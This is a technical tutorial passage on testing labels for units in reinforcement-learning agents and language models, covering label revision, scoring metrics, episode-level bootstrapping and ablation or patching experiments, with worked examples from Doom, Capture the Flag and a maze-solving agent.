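Producing the right situation is harder in an agent's environment than in text. A language model can immediately write a sentence containing "won't", but to test "key seen but out of reach", it would have to design a level, and the agent would then have to look in the right direction. A loop for agents would therefore need to check each episode's ground-truth variables and discard the episode if the intended situation didn't arise. It should not use the unit's activation for that check, because doing so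 could discard real counterexamples.

### Choosing a revision

Before changing a label, the researcher should rule out a timing error in the log and a badly chosen activation threshold. Finding what several counterexamples have in common then helps the researcher choose among five responses.

| What the counterexamples show | Response | Example | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit is off for some of the things that the label covers | Narrow the label | "Item in view" becomes "health pack in view" | Off for an item not yet tried |
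| The unit is off for the right thing in some circumstances | Add a condition | "Key seen" becomes "key seen and not yet held" | Off after the pick-up in new layouts |
| The unit is on for similar things that the label leaves out | Broaden the label | "Green armour in view" becomes "armour in view" | On for blue armour, which no recording contained |
| The unit is on for something unrelated | Split the label in two | "Key in view" and, separately, "low health" | On for either one without the other |
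| Nothing in common | Give up | No label | None |

Broadening a label with a general term makes a stronger claim than broadening it with a list. "Armour in view" implies that the unit will activate when the agent sees blue armour, whereas "green armour OR red armour in view" implies that it will stay off, which few people who write such a list mean.

Splitting a label requires separate evidence for each meaning. For neurons in language models, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop that breaks a first, deliberately inclusive label into single conditions, groups similar conditions into meanings and refines each meaning separately. It found an average of two to six meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Refinement raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, and the gains had nearly stopped after five rounds. The extra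 meanings need checking, as long formulas do, because some may be accidental.

It is best to decide in advance when to stop revising a label, for example after five attempts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that when the original label keeps scoring higher than its revisions, the feature usually has several meanings or no clear one. They also flag a feature if quite different labels score equally well. OpenAI mentions that a neuron may instead represent a single concept for which people have no word. In such cases, recording "no label found" is more accurate than recording the least bad candidate.

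Keeping several candidate labels reduces the temptation to defend a favourite. The automated researcher in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) states three to five hypotheses after each round of results and then proposes the next experiments. The most informative experiments are those for which the candidates predict different results.

### Telling a revision from a patch

A researcher can explain away any counterexample by adding an exception to the label. If the unit stays off in one episode although the agent saw the key, both "key seen, except when the agent is turning left" and "key seen from close up" may fit every recorded step. To find out whether either is a real revision, the researcher must derive a prediction about a situation that nobody has examined, write it down and then test it. "Key seen from close up" predicts that the unit will switch on as the key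 gets nearer, whichever way the agent is turning. The other label predicts that the unit will stay off during left turns, however near the key is. A label that excludes only the episode with the counterexample makes no new prediction, so it is not a real revision.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) includes a similar safeguard in its instructions to the language model. Each new hypothesis must be falsifiable, and if earlier ones failed, the model must explain why and restrict the new one accordingly. Explaining the failure is useful because the explanation usually implies something about other cases. If the unit stayed off because of distance, distance should matter for every key in every maze.

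The test should concentrate on situations where the old and new labels disagree. If they disagree on only 2% of ordinary steps, their accuracy across all ordinary steps can differ by at most two percentage points. Five contrast episodes in which they make opposite predictions would be more informative. If the new label were no better than chance, it would get all five right about 3% of the time. But if a researcher tries four revisions that are no better than chance, each on its own five episodes, there is about a 12% chance that at least one will pass, so later revisions need more episodes.

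Episodes that led to a revision can't also confirm it. For example, the only evidence for the armour unit's revised label is the episodes that prompted the revision. Episodes used to choose between revisions have also influenced the label, so the researcher needs to set aside other episodes and not look at them until the label is final.

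## Scoring a label on episodes it was not made from

Once a label is final, the researcher tests it on the episodes set aside at the start. A script uses the ground-truth variables to mark the steps where the label is true, and also marks the steps where the unit is active. The threshold for "active" must come from the earlier episodes, because tuning it on the test episodes would raise the score. Comparing the two sets of marks produces four counts, which researchers combine into one number in many ways.

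### Seven scores from one log

Suppose the test episodes contain 10,000 steps. The label is true on 200 of them, the unit is active on 260, and both hold on 180. That leaves 20 steps where only the label is true, 80 where only the unit is active, and 9,720 where neither holds.

- P(label | active) is the share of active steps on which the label holds: 180 / 260 = 0.69. It is low when the label is too narrow.
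- P(active | label) is the share of label-true steps on which the unit is active: 180 / 200 = 0.90. It is low when the label is too broad.
- Jaccard similarity, the score behind the LunarLander and Blackjack labels, is 180 / (180 + 20 + 80) = 0.64.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two scores: 2 × 180 / (200 + 260) = 0.78.
- Correlation measures how closely the activation follows the label, coded as 1 or 0. If the activation is also coded as 1 or 0, it is (180 × 9,720 − 20 × 80) / √(200 × 9,800 × 260 × 9,740) = 0.78.
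- AUC is the chance that the unit is more active on a random label-true step than on a random label-false step, with ties counting half. With only two activation levels, it is the average of 180 / 200 and 9,720 / 9,800, or 0.95.
- Accuracy is the share of steps on which label and unit agree: (180 + 9,720) / 10,000 = 0.99.

Accuracy is so high because 97% of the steps are ones on which nothing happened. A unit that never became active would score 0.98.

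AUC has a similar weakness. Suppose a second unit is active on the same 180 label-true steps but on 800 label-false steps instead of 80. More than four fifths of its active steps don't match the label, and its Jaccard similarity is only 0.18. Its AUC is still 0.91, because AUC compares the 720 extra errors with all 9,800 label-false steps. A researcher who saw only the AUC would think the two units nearly equal. This matters for a Sokoban-playing agent whose channels researchers scored by AUC.

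Jaccard similarity and F1 ignore the steps where neither holds, so rare events don't inflate them. F1 = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so the two always rank labels in the same order and only one needs to be reported. Common events can inflate both, as the LunarLander labels showed. Correlation is near zero for an unrelated label, however common it is.

Papers differ on which quantity they call "precision" and which they call "recall". Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their precision is P(active | label), which is 0.90 in the log. Other researchers treat the unit as a detector of the labelled event, so their precision is P(label | active), which is 0.69. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the first convention and point out that a 2015 study of image networks by Zhou and colleagues used the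 second.

### Deliberately spoiling a label

Oikarinen and colleagues use six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) to illustrate the problem of choosing a score. An imaginary neuron is active for the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | P(label \| active) | P(active \| label) | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
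| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit is active for all pets and nothing else. P(label | active) is the same for "pet" and "animal", and P(active | label) is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Of the three measures, only Jaccard similarity gives "pet" a higher score than the other labels.

They turned this idea into two tests of the scores themselves. The missing-labels test takes a good label and changes a random half of its true cases to false, which makes it too narrow. The extra-labels test marks random false cases as true until the label has twice as many true cases, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall both times. Applied to the invented log, the tests give these average results:

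| Score | Original label | Half the true steps removed | True steps doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(label \| active) | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| P(active \| label) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Correlation | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 scores. They used real units from image and language models in eight settings, and simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every test. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, Jaccard similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve). On the real units, accuracy fell in only 24% of the missing-labels tests and 70% of the extra-labels tests. AUC as defined here, which they call "inverse AUC",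 fell in 53% of the missing-labels tests. Their plain AUC exchanges the roles of label and unit, and it fails the extra-labels test.

In the simulated units, most scores work when the label is true about half the time, but the drops in accuracy and AUC shrink towards zero as the label becomes rarer. This makes the AUC-based search of Bykov and colleagues, which avoids very broad labels, poor at detecting when a label for a rare event is too narrow.

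Random changes are a crude model of how labels go wrong, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image network using real subcategories and supercategories, and the same five scores passed. In an agent's recording, errors also come in runs. For example, a label that misses one sighting is wrong at every step of it. Neither version of the tests covers such runs.

A score can also pass and still be a poor choice. In a further comparison, on units whose function was already known, correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1. Cosine similarity came next at 0.87, but it depends on the unit's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores stayed the same. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor choice for flag units, whose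 average activation depends mainly on how early the event happens. Most of the units in this comparison came from final layers, and memory units may behave differently.

For an agent, P(label | active) and P(active | label) are the most informative pair, because they show which way a label fails. Correlation is a reasonable single number to report with them. The researcher should also report how often the label is true and how many separate events the test episodes contain.

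Even a good correlation may not be specific to one unit. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that neuron 54 in its Pong agent helps predict future reward, and this neuron has a correlation of 0.516 with that prediction. But neuron 42, which the paper assigns mainly to choosing actions, has a correlation of 0.513 with it. A correlation of 0.516 also means that neuron 54 accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the prediction. Scoring each label on several units, and each unit on several labels, reveals such near-ties.

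### How GPT-4's labels fared

Huang and colleagues' test of neuron labels written by GPT-4 also shows how much two scores for the same label can differ. Bills and colleagues had scored each label by asking GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activations from it, then correlating the predictions with the real values. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8 and tested each in both directions.

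The researchers tested whether a label was too broad by having the language model GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. They then measured whether the neuron became active on those sentences. To test whether the label was too narrow, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones.

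The average F1 was 0.56, alongside the P(active | label) of 0.64 and P(label | active) of 0.50 mentioned earlier. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

Across the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's original score. This is partly because the original scores were all high and so varied little. The original scoring method also had a flaw. It used ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only for "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The label would therefore nearly always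 get a perfect score, even though the neuron is inactive for "2001". Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed the effect. Correlation, used as a scoring metric, passed both their tests on ordinary samples but failed the extra-labels test when half of the sample came from the highest activations.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features stay inactive on texts similar to those that activate them. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones, without using a label. The share of new texts that activate the feature approximates P(active | label) for an ideal label. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth.

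Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate it, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures. The equivalent test for an agent is to recreate, in new layouts, the situations that activate a unit and count how often the unit responds.

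Researchers often test a label by comparing generated examples of the concept with a collection of ordinary inputs that they assume don't contain it. That assumption is sometimes wrong. Tests on agents mostly avoid this problem because researchers can read from the simulator whether the key is in view at every step, and so don't have to guess which steps belong in each set.

### The Capture the Flag neuron

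In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. DeepMind trained agents to play it in a version of the shooter game Quake III Arena, with two players a side and a new map for each five-minute game. The agent sees only what a player would see on the screen, and its memory consists mainly of two LSTMs, one updating less often than the other. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes one neuron as active "if and only if" the agent's teammate had the flag. If that is right, P(label | active) and P(active | label) are both 1.

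The paper's most prominent number, an AUC of 91%, comes from a broader study of what the agent's memory contains, not from this neuron. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes/no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag, and asked each about five moments from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, which gave 200 ground-truth variables. At 15 observations a second, 20 frames is at most about 1.3 seconds, so these offsets don't test long-term memory.

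For each variable, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict its value from a weighted sum of all the units in the hidden state. They used 4.5 million game situations and put each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set. The regression detected that both flags were "stray" (dropped away from their bases) with an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% when it was applied to an agent trained only by playing against itself.

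So the 91% is for a different variable and was measured on the whole hidden state. A combination of units can score well even when no single unit has a clear meaning. Huang and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to 16 randomly chosen neurons, and its average F1 was 0.69, higher than GPT-4's labels achieved for single neurons. A classifier with an AUC of 91% can also raise many false alarms. Typically, it is right on about 83% of steps where the variable is true and 83% of steps where it is false. If both flags were stray on 1% of steps, about 95% of its alarms would be false.

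According to the supplement, to choose single neurons the researchers recorded 100 games (450,000 steps) against scripted opponents of medium skill. For each variable, they fitted a decision tree with one split, a rule of the form "if this neuron is above this threshold, answer yes". The algorithm tries every neuron and picks the split that makes the two sides purest, as measured by the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a side's steps on which the label is true. In the invented log, splitting on the unit reduces the average impurity from 0.039 to 0.015. The researchers counted a neuron as "distinctly selective" if the rule's accuracy exceeded 97%.

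That threshold is weaker than "if and only if". It permits errors on 3% of steps, or 9 seconds in a five-minute game, and these errors matter more when the label is rarely true. A neuron could reach 97% while missing a tenth of the steps on which the teammate held the flag if those made up 30% of all steps, or more than half of them if they made up only 5%. Reporting P(label | active) and P(active | label) would have shown how often the neuron was active without the flag being held, and how often it missed steps when the flag was held.

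The supplement mentions no separate test games for this step, so the same games seem to have been used to choose the neuron, set the threshold and measure the accuracy. Overfitting is probably a minor problem, because the rule is simple and 100 games should contain many separate flag pick-ups. The choice of opponents is a bigger limitation, since a neuron that tracks the flag against one kind of scripted player might not do so in other games.

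The agent also sees the status of the flags on its screen. In a two-player team, if the opponents' flag is taken and the agent isn't carrying it, the teammate must be. The neuron might therefore combine the current display with the agent's own status, without using any memory of the pick-up. A related neuron, which encodes whether an opponent is holding the agent's flag, provides some evidence for this. In one example, it was most sensitive first to the opponent carrying the flag, then to both opponents, and then to the on-screen information once the flag was back at base. Hiding the display while the teammate carries the flag out of sight would show whether the teammate neuron keeps its value without the display.

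The label also depends on when in training the researchers examined the agent. After about 45,000 games, the information about the teammate was spread over many units. By about 200,000 of the 450,000 training games, a single neuron carried it. Someone who searched for a teammate neuron at 45,000 games might have concluded that the agent did not represent who had the flag. In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's article on the work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) mention another neuron that is active when the opponents have taken the agent's flag. The fully trained agent had four highly selective neurons, while the agent trained by self-play with extra rewards for game events had two.

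### Onset, hold and reset

The scores so far treat every step alike, which suits the present claim. A label for a flag unit makes a record claim, so a test should also measure how soon the unit changes after the event and how long it keeps the new value. Six invented test episodes illustrate this for the label "the key has been in view":

| Episode | Key first in view | Unit switches on | Unit switches off | Episode ends | Delay | Hold |
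|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | Never | 402 | 2 | 300 or more |
| 2 | 60 | 61 | 101 | 350 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 220 | 223 | Never | 343 | 3 | 120 or more |
| 4 | 150 | 152 | Never | 362 | 2 | 210 or more |
| 5 | 300 | Never | – | 400 | – | – |
| 6 | 90 | 92 | Never | 172 | 2 | 80 or more |

The Jaccard similarity over all the steps is 750 / 1,109, or 0.68. This figure combines three separate faults. The early switch-off in episode 2 accounts for 249 of the 359 missing steps, the missed sighting in episode 5 for 100, and the five delays for 10. If the key had appeared at step 10 in episode 5, the same miss would have accounted for 390 missing steps. It is clearer to report that the unit switched on after five of six sightings, with a median delay of two steps, and switched off early once.

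The script should start searching for the onset before the event. Otherwise, it would record a delay of zero for the two health-pack units in the Doom agent, which changed four steps before the pick-up. It should also ignore brief flickers, for example by counting an onset only if the unit stays above the threshold for three steps.

Most of these episodes ended while the unit was still on, so we don't know how long it would have held. Two of the five holds lasted 200 steps, one ended when the unit switched off after 40 steps, and the other two were cut short when their episodes ended. Counting those two as failures would be wrong. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, handles such cases. At each switch-off, it multiplies the running estimate by the share of episodes in which the unit stayed on, counting only episodes still running. Here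 all five were running at the only switch-off, so the estimate is 4/5, or 80%, for any hold from 40 to 300 steps. Few episodes ran that long, so the estimate is weak for longer holds. The method also assumes that episodes don't tend to end just before the unit would have switched off.

The researcher also needs to count how often the unit switches on in episodes where the key never appears, because onset and hold don't cover these false alarms. If the label includes a reset, such as the agent picking up the key, the researcher also needs to measure the delay between that event and the unit switching off in the same way.

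### Resampling whole episodes

All these numbers need a margin of error. Suppose the 10,000-step log consists of ten 1,000-step episodes, each with a single 20-step sighting of the key, and P(active | label) is 0.90. Treating the 200 label-true steps as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 0.94. That interval is too narrow if the unit was active throughout nine sightings and inactive throughout the other, because the evidence is then nine successes in ten trials rather than 180 in 200.

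Resampling by episode, a form of the bootstrap, takes this into account. A script draws ten episodes at random from the ten, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then pools their steps and recalculates the score. The script repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. In this example it runs from 0.70 to 1.00, more than three times as wide as the other interval.

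If the unit had instead switched on two steps late at every sighting, every episode would score 0.90, so the overall score would be the same but the interval would shrink to a single point. That interval would correctly reflect the constant delay, but it would make ten episodes look like stronger evidence than they are. Resampling can only repeat failures in the sample. If the unit had caught all ten sightings, every resample would score 1, although the true rate of missed sightings could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

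The researcher should resample whole groups, choosing the largest groups whose members resemble each other. If several episodes use the same maze, this means drawing mazes instead of episodes. For the Capture the Flag neurons, it means drawing from the 100 games instead of the 450,000 steps.

To compare an original label with its revision, the script should score both on the same resampled episodes and record the revision's score minus the original's each time. Some episodes are hard for both labels, and scoring both on the same episodes removes that source of variation. The revision is clearly better if the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above zero.

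## Changing a unit's value to test its effect on behaviour

A label can match a unit's activity on every test step even if the unit has no effect on the agent's behaviour. A unit's activation can affect behaviour through the weights that turn the hidden state into action scores and through the next hidden state. If the weights on both routes are close to zero, the unit's value doesn't affect what the agent does. Training can still produce such a unit. In the Doom agent, for example, a unit could contribute only to the estimate of future reward, which isn't used to choose actions.

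Some agents hardly need their memory. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained LSTM controllers to move a simulated robot arm to a target, then held the whole memory at its average values. One group of agents, which had only a camera image as input, reached 98.8% of targets, compared with 100% before the change. In a second group, trained with randomly changing colours and textures, success fell from 98.3% to 65.8%. Even an accurate label for a memory unit in the first group would therefore describe something the agents barely need for the task.

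A test of the use claim must therefore change the unit itself, not the input as in the LunarLander tests.

### Four interventions and their controls

A test compares two runs of the same episode from the same random seed, like the paired runs with and without the key, except that the researcher changes the unit's value in one run.

Suppose that, according to its label, a unit records that the key has been in view and, when on, makes the agent turn back at the locked door. Each intervention on the unit then has its own prediction, risk and control.

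| Intervention | What the label predicts | Main risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the unit to zero | An agent that has seen the key no longer turns back | Zero may be an abnormal value, or may carry a meaning of its own | Set the same number of random units to zero |
| Set the unit to its mean | The same, if the mean is close to "off" | The mean of a flag unit lies between "off" and "on" | Set the same number of random units to their means |
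| Copy the value from an episode where the agent saw the key (a false memory) | An agent that has never seen the key turns back | The rest of the memory contradicts the copied value | Copy the value from another episode without the key, which should change nothing |
| Hold a chosen value | The agent turns back more often as the value approaches "on" | A value outside the normal range may disrupt anything | Push random units equally far, relative to their normal ranges |

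Every test also needs a behaviour that should not change. If the agent starts walking into walls, the intervention has damaged it generally, and we learn little about the key from its failure to turn back.

Comparing the result with the removal of random units can change the conclusion. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a language model in which some units compute explicit logical combinations such as "A and not B". Removing all of these units from the trained model raised its prediction error by 5.16 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms). Removing an equal number of random ordinary units raised it almost as much, by 4.63 nats, so the first result alone does not show that the logical units are especially important. Earlier in training the gap was much wider, at 3.20 against 1.11 nats.

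### Choosing the replacement value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. Dai and colleagues chose the mean as the replacement value because a network may have learned to rely on a constant. If a unit stays at 0.8 throughout every episode and has a weight of 0.5 for turning left, it always adds 0.4 to the score for that action. Setting it to zero would change the agent's behaviour even though the unit carries no information about the game.

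In image networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) adds the option of setting a unit to its most common value.

The choice of replacement value can decide the result for a flag unit. Suppose a unit is 0 before the agent sees the key and 1 afterwards, and is 1 in 60% of recorded steps. The agent turns back whenever the value is above 0.5. If the researcher replaces the value in episodes where the agent has seen the key, a value of 0 stops the agent from turning back, but the recorded mean of 0.6 does not.

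| Replacement | Value | How often the agent turns back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Always |
| Zero | 0 | Never |
| Mean | 0.6 | Always |
| Most common value | 1 | Always |
| Value from a random recorded step | 0 or 1 | 60% of the time |

Replacing the unit's value with its mean or its most common value would make the unit appear to have no effect, although it controls the decision completely. A randomly chosen recorded value works better, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers this probably the most principled method, because the network really produces such values. The paper also points out that using the mean tests the effect of an average activation, while repeated random draws give the average of many effects. For a unit that flags an event, the clearest choice is a value from an episode that is as similar as possible except that the event hasn't happened.

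### When zero has a meaning

Setting a unit to zero can give the agent false information. Under the three-value reading of the Doom agent's armour unit, the value is negative when the agent has seen only red armour, near zero when it has seen neither red nor green, and positive when it has seen green. Setting the unit to zero after the agent has seen either would therefore give it a false record of having seen neither.

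Suppose again that its weight is 1 for turning left and 0 for going forward, and that its three values are −0.9, 0 and 0.9. Setting it to zero has three different effects:

- After the agent has seen only the red armour, turning left becomes about 2.5 times as likely relative to going forward (e^0.9 ≈ 2.5).
- Before it has seen either armour, nothing changes.
- After it has seen the green armour, turning left becomes about 2.5 times less likely relative to going forward.

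An average over all steps could be close to zero because the first and last effects cancel. The researcher should therefore analyse the three situations separately, and test replacing a positive value both with zero and with a negative value from a comparable episode.

Zero can also be the right "off" value. Lakretz and colleagues found two LSTM units, one for singular subjects and one for plural, and each stores its own kind of subject as a negative number. For the other kind, the network clears the cell and keeps the input gate mostly shut, which should leave the value near zero. Setting either unit to zero therefore roughly reproduces its state for a subject of the other kind.

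### Masking the Doom agent's memory

Jaunet and colleagues also worked with a smaller Doom agent, which has a GRU memory of 32 entries. Before each decision, they multiplied the memory by a mask, a list of 32 zeros and ones, to set chosen entries to zero. For example, in a three-entry memory, the mask (1, 0, 1) would turn the values (0.7, −0.4, 0.1) into (0.7, 0, 0.1). The agent keeps its original weights, so the researcher can compare its route under the mask with its normal one.

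The researchers wanted to learn what the entries do and which ones the agent could do without, since a smaller memory takes less time and energy to train. Checking whether the agent still collects all four items without an entry helps show whether it needs that entry, but not whether the entry's label is right. To test the label "has gathered the health pack", the researchers would have to check whether the agent, without that entry, stops seeking the soul-sphere after gathering the pack but otherwise plays as before.

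The result also depends on where the mask acts. If it changes only the values used to choose the action, the full memory still passes to the next step, and a masked entry can influence later decisions through other entries. Masking the values carried forward as well removes that influence. Comparing the two versions shows how much of an entry's effect passes through later memory.

Testing every possible mask is impractical because 32 entries allow more than 4 billion masks, including 32 that remove one entry and 496 that remove two. A mask of zeros and ones also can't give the agent a false memory. For the two health-pack units in the larger agent, a false-memory test would copy their values from after a pick-up into an episode where the agent has gathered nothing. If these units make the agent look for the soul-sphere, it should walk straight to the sphere on seeing it, lose 0.25 points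 and end the episode. Few other explanations would predict this mistake.

### Redirecting a maze-solving agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test of this kind on a game agent. The agent sees a picture of the whole maze and has no recurrent memory, so a copied value gives it a false perception rather than a false memory. During training, a piece of cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for that corner.

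A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at the activations while moving the cheese and found 11 channels that seemed to track its position. They then replaced the values of these channels with values from other mazes and checked the agent's most likely action at squares where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

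The label predicts no change when the cheese is in the same place, so the 11% rate of change shows that the channels also carry something else. When the cheese is in a different place, the label predicts a change in fewer than 100% of cases, because the new position may lie in the same direction or the agent may be heading for the corner anyway.

A separate test on 30 mazes included random channels as a control. It measured the average change in the action probabilities over all open squares.

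| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Changing the cheese's position added 0.38 percentage points for the cheese-tracking channels and nothing for the random ones, which is consistent with the label. But 0.88 of the cheese-tracking channels' 1.26 points appeared even when the position stayed the same. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than expected, and suggest that the channels they chose may affect the actions more than most channels do.

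Researchers held one of a layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, at +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the value by hand on one maze. The edit didn't always work, and it was less effective for places far from the usual route to the top right corner.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to a target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 over all targets when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The difference compounds over many steps. If each step had exactly these probabilities, the agent would follow a ten-step route without deviating 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of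 the network must also track the cheese.

These edits were compared with the unedited agent and with real cheese. An equally strong edit to channels that don't track cheese would help show that the effect depends on the channel as well as the position.

Mini and colleagues also recorded how the whole layer changes when cheese is present. When they subtracted this change, the agent was much less likely to go for the cheese and often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding an extra copy of the change had no effect, so a researcher who had tried only that would have wrongly concluded that the change didn't influence behaviour.

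### Removing groups of units from a control policy

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, removed units from agents trained on three control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, and balancing a pole on a cart. Each network had 400 units in its first layer and 300 in its second. The researchers set a block of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, then moved the block along by ten units and repeated the test. The blocks covered from 5% to 90% of a layer. Setting units to zero is less of a problem here than in a GRU because these units normally output zero whenever their input is negative.

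The effect depended on the task. Removing 30% of the first layer usually harmed both swing-up agents but didn't affect the balancing agent, which generally still worked with up to half of that layer removed. Removing 30% of the second layer nearly always harmed the two agents that control a cart, while the pendulum agent often performed almost as well as before. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. But each task had a separately trained network, so the same layer doesn't necessarily have the same function in all three.

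Some removals raised the score, perhaps because the units had been interfering with each other. Other removals changed nothing, and Meyes and colleagues suggest that those units may contribute nothing to the task or that other units may carry the same information.

Overlapping blocks can help to separate these explanations. In the cart swing-up task, removing units 100 to 119 made the agent fail. Each block of 20 starts ten units after the previous one, so the neighbouring blocks are 90 to 109 and 110 to 129. If the agent still worked when either of those blocks was removed on its own, probably no single unit between 100 and 119 was essential. The failure would require removing units from both halves of the block, which suggests that each half could partly replace the other. Testing those 20 units one at a time might have shown no effect.

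### Warnings from language networks

A famous example of a readable unit is the "sentiment neuron" in an LSTM trained on Amazon reviews. Its value predicts whether a review is positive. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained a simple classifier on the LSTM's final memory and compared its accuracy with and without this neuron.

| Input to the classifier | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
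|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.5% | 91.5% |

The sentiment neuron is almost sufficient by itself, but it is also almost unnecessary. On the short reviews, a random set of 100 neurons usually gave better results than it did alone.

This doesn't show that the original network ignored the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, so the classifier could learn to use other neurons instead. They also deleted the neuron only from the classifier's input, so it was still active while the LSTM read the review and could have passed information to other neurons. Deleting a unit from the input to an agent's policy and retraining the policy would likewise test whether other units could replace it. Testing whether the trained agent relies on the unit requires keeping the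 weights fixed.

Lakretz and colleagues tested the singular and plural units in an LSTM by setting every unit in the network to zero, one at a time. The other 1,298 units acted as controls and showed that losing one unit normally does less harm. Sentences with the other kind of subject were a second control. For example, ablating the singular unit should not change the network's behaviour on sentences with plural subjects.

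The choice of test sentences also affected the results. On a mixed set drawn from real text, removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Only the specially designed sentences showed how much the network depended on the singular unit. An agent's average score over ordinary episodes could similarly hide a unit's role.

Oskin's language model gives the opposite result for single units. One readable unit in its first layer distinguishes common function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing its output changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then removed the whole direction associated with this distinction. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in a layer, and for a direction d of length 1, removing it from a vector h gives

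h′ = h − (h · d) d

Removing the distinction from every unit's contribution at once did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal length, mostly in predictions at function words. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, it did 228 times as much. Oskin concludes that the single units are redundant rather than irrelevant.

That conclusion is plausible, but the ratios may exaggerate the difference. The layer's activations may vary very little along a random direction, so removing it does almost no damage, and 148 times that damage can still be small. A fairer control would be a direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along the tested direction, with the damage from removing each reported in nats.

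### Telling an unused unit from a redundant one

When changing a unit has no effect, the researcher should first check the test. The agent may have seen the key again after the change, or the network may have restored the unit's value at the next step. Other units may also have copied the information before the change, so it is safest to change the unit from the moment of the event onwards. Action probabilities are a more sensitive measure than actions, because changing a unit can make turning back less likely without changing the most likely action. Finding no effect in 20 episodes is also still consistent with an effect in up to 14% of cases.

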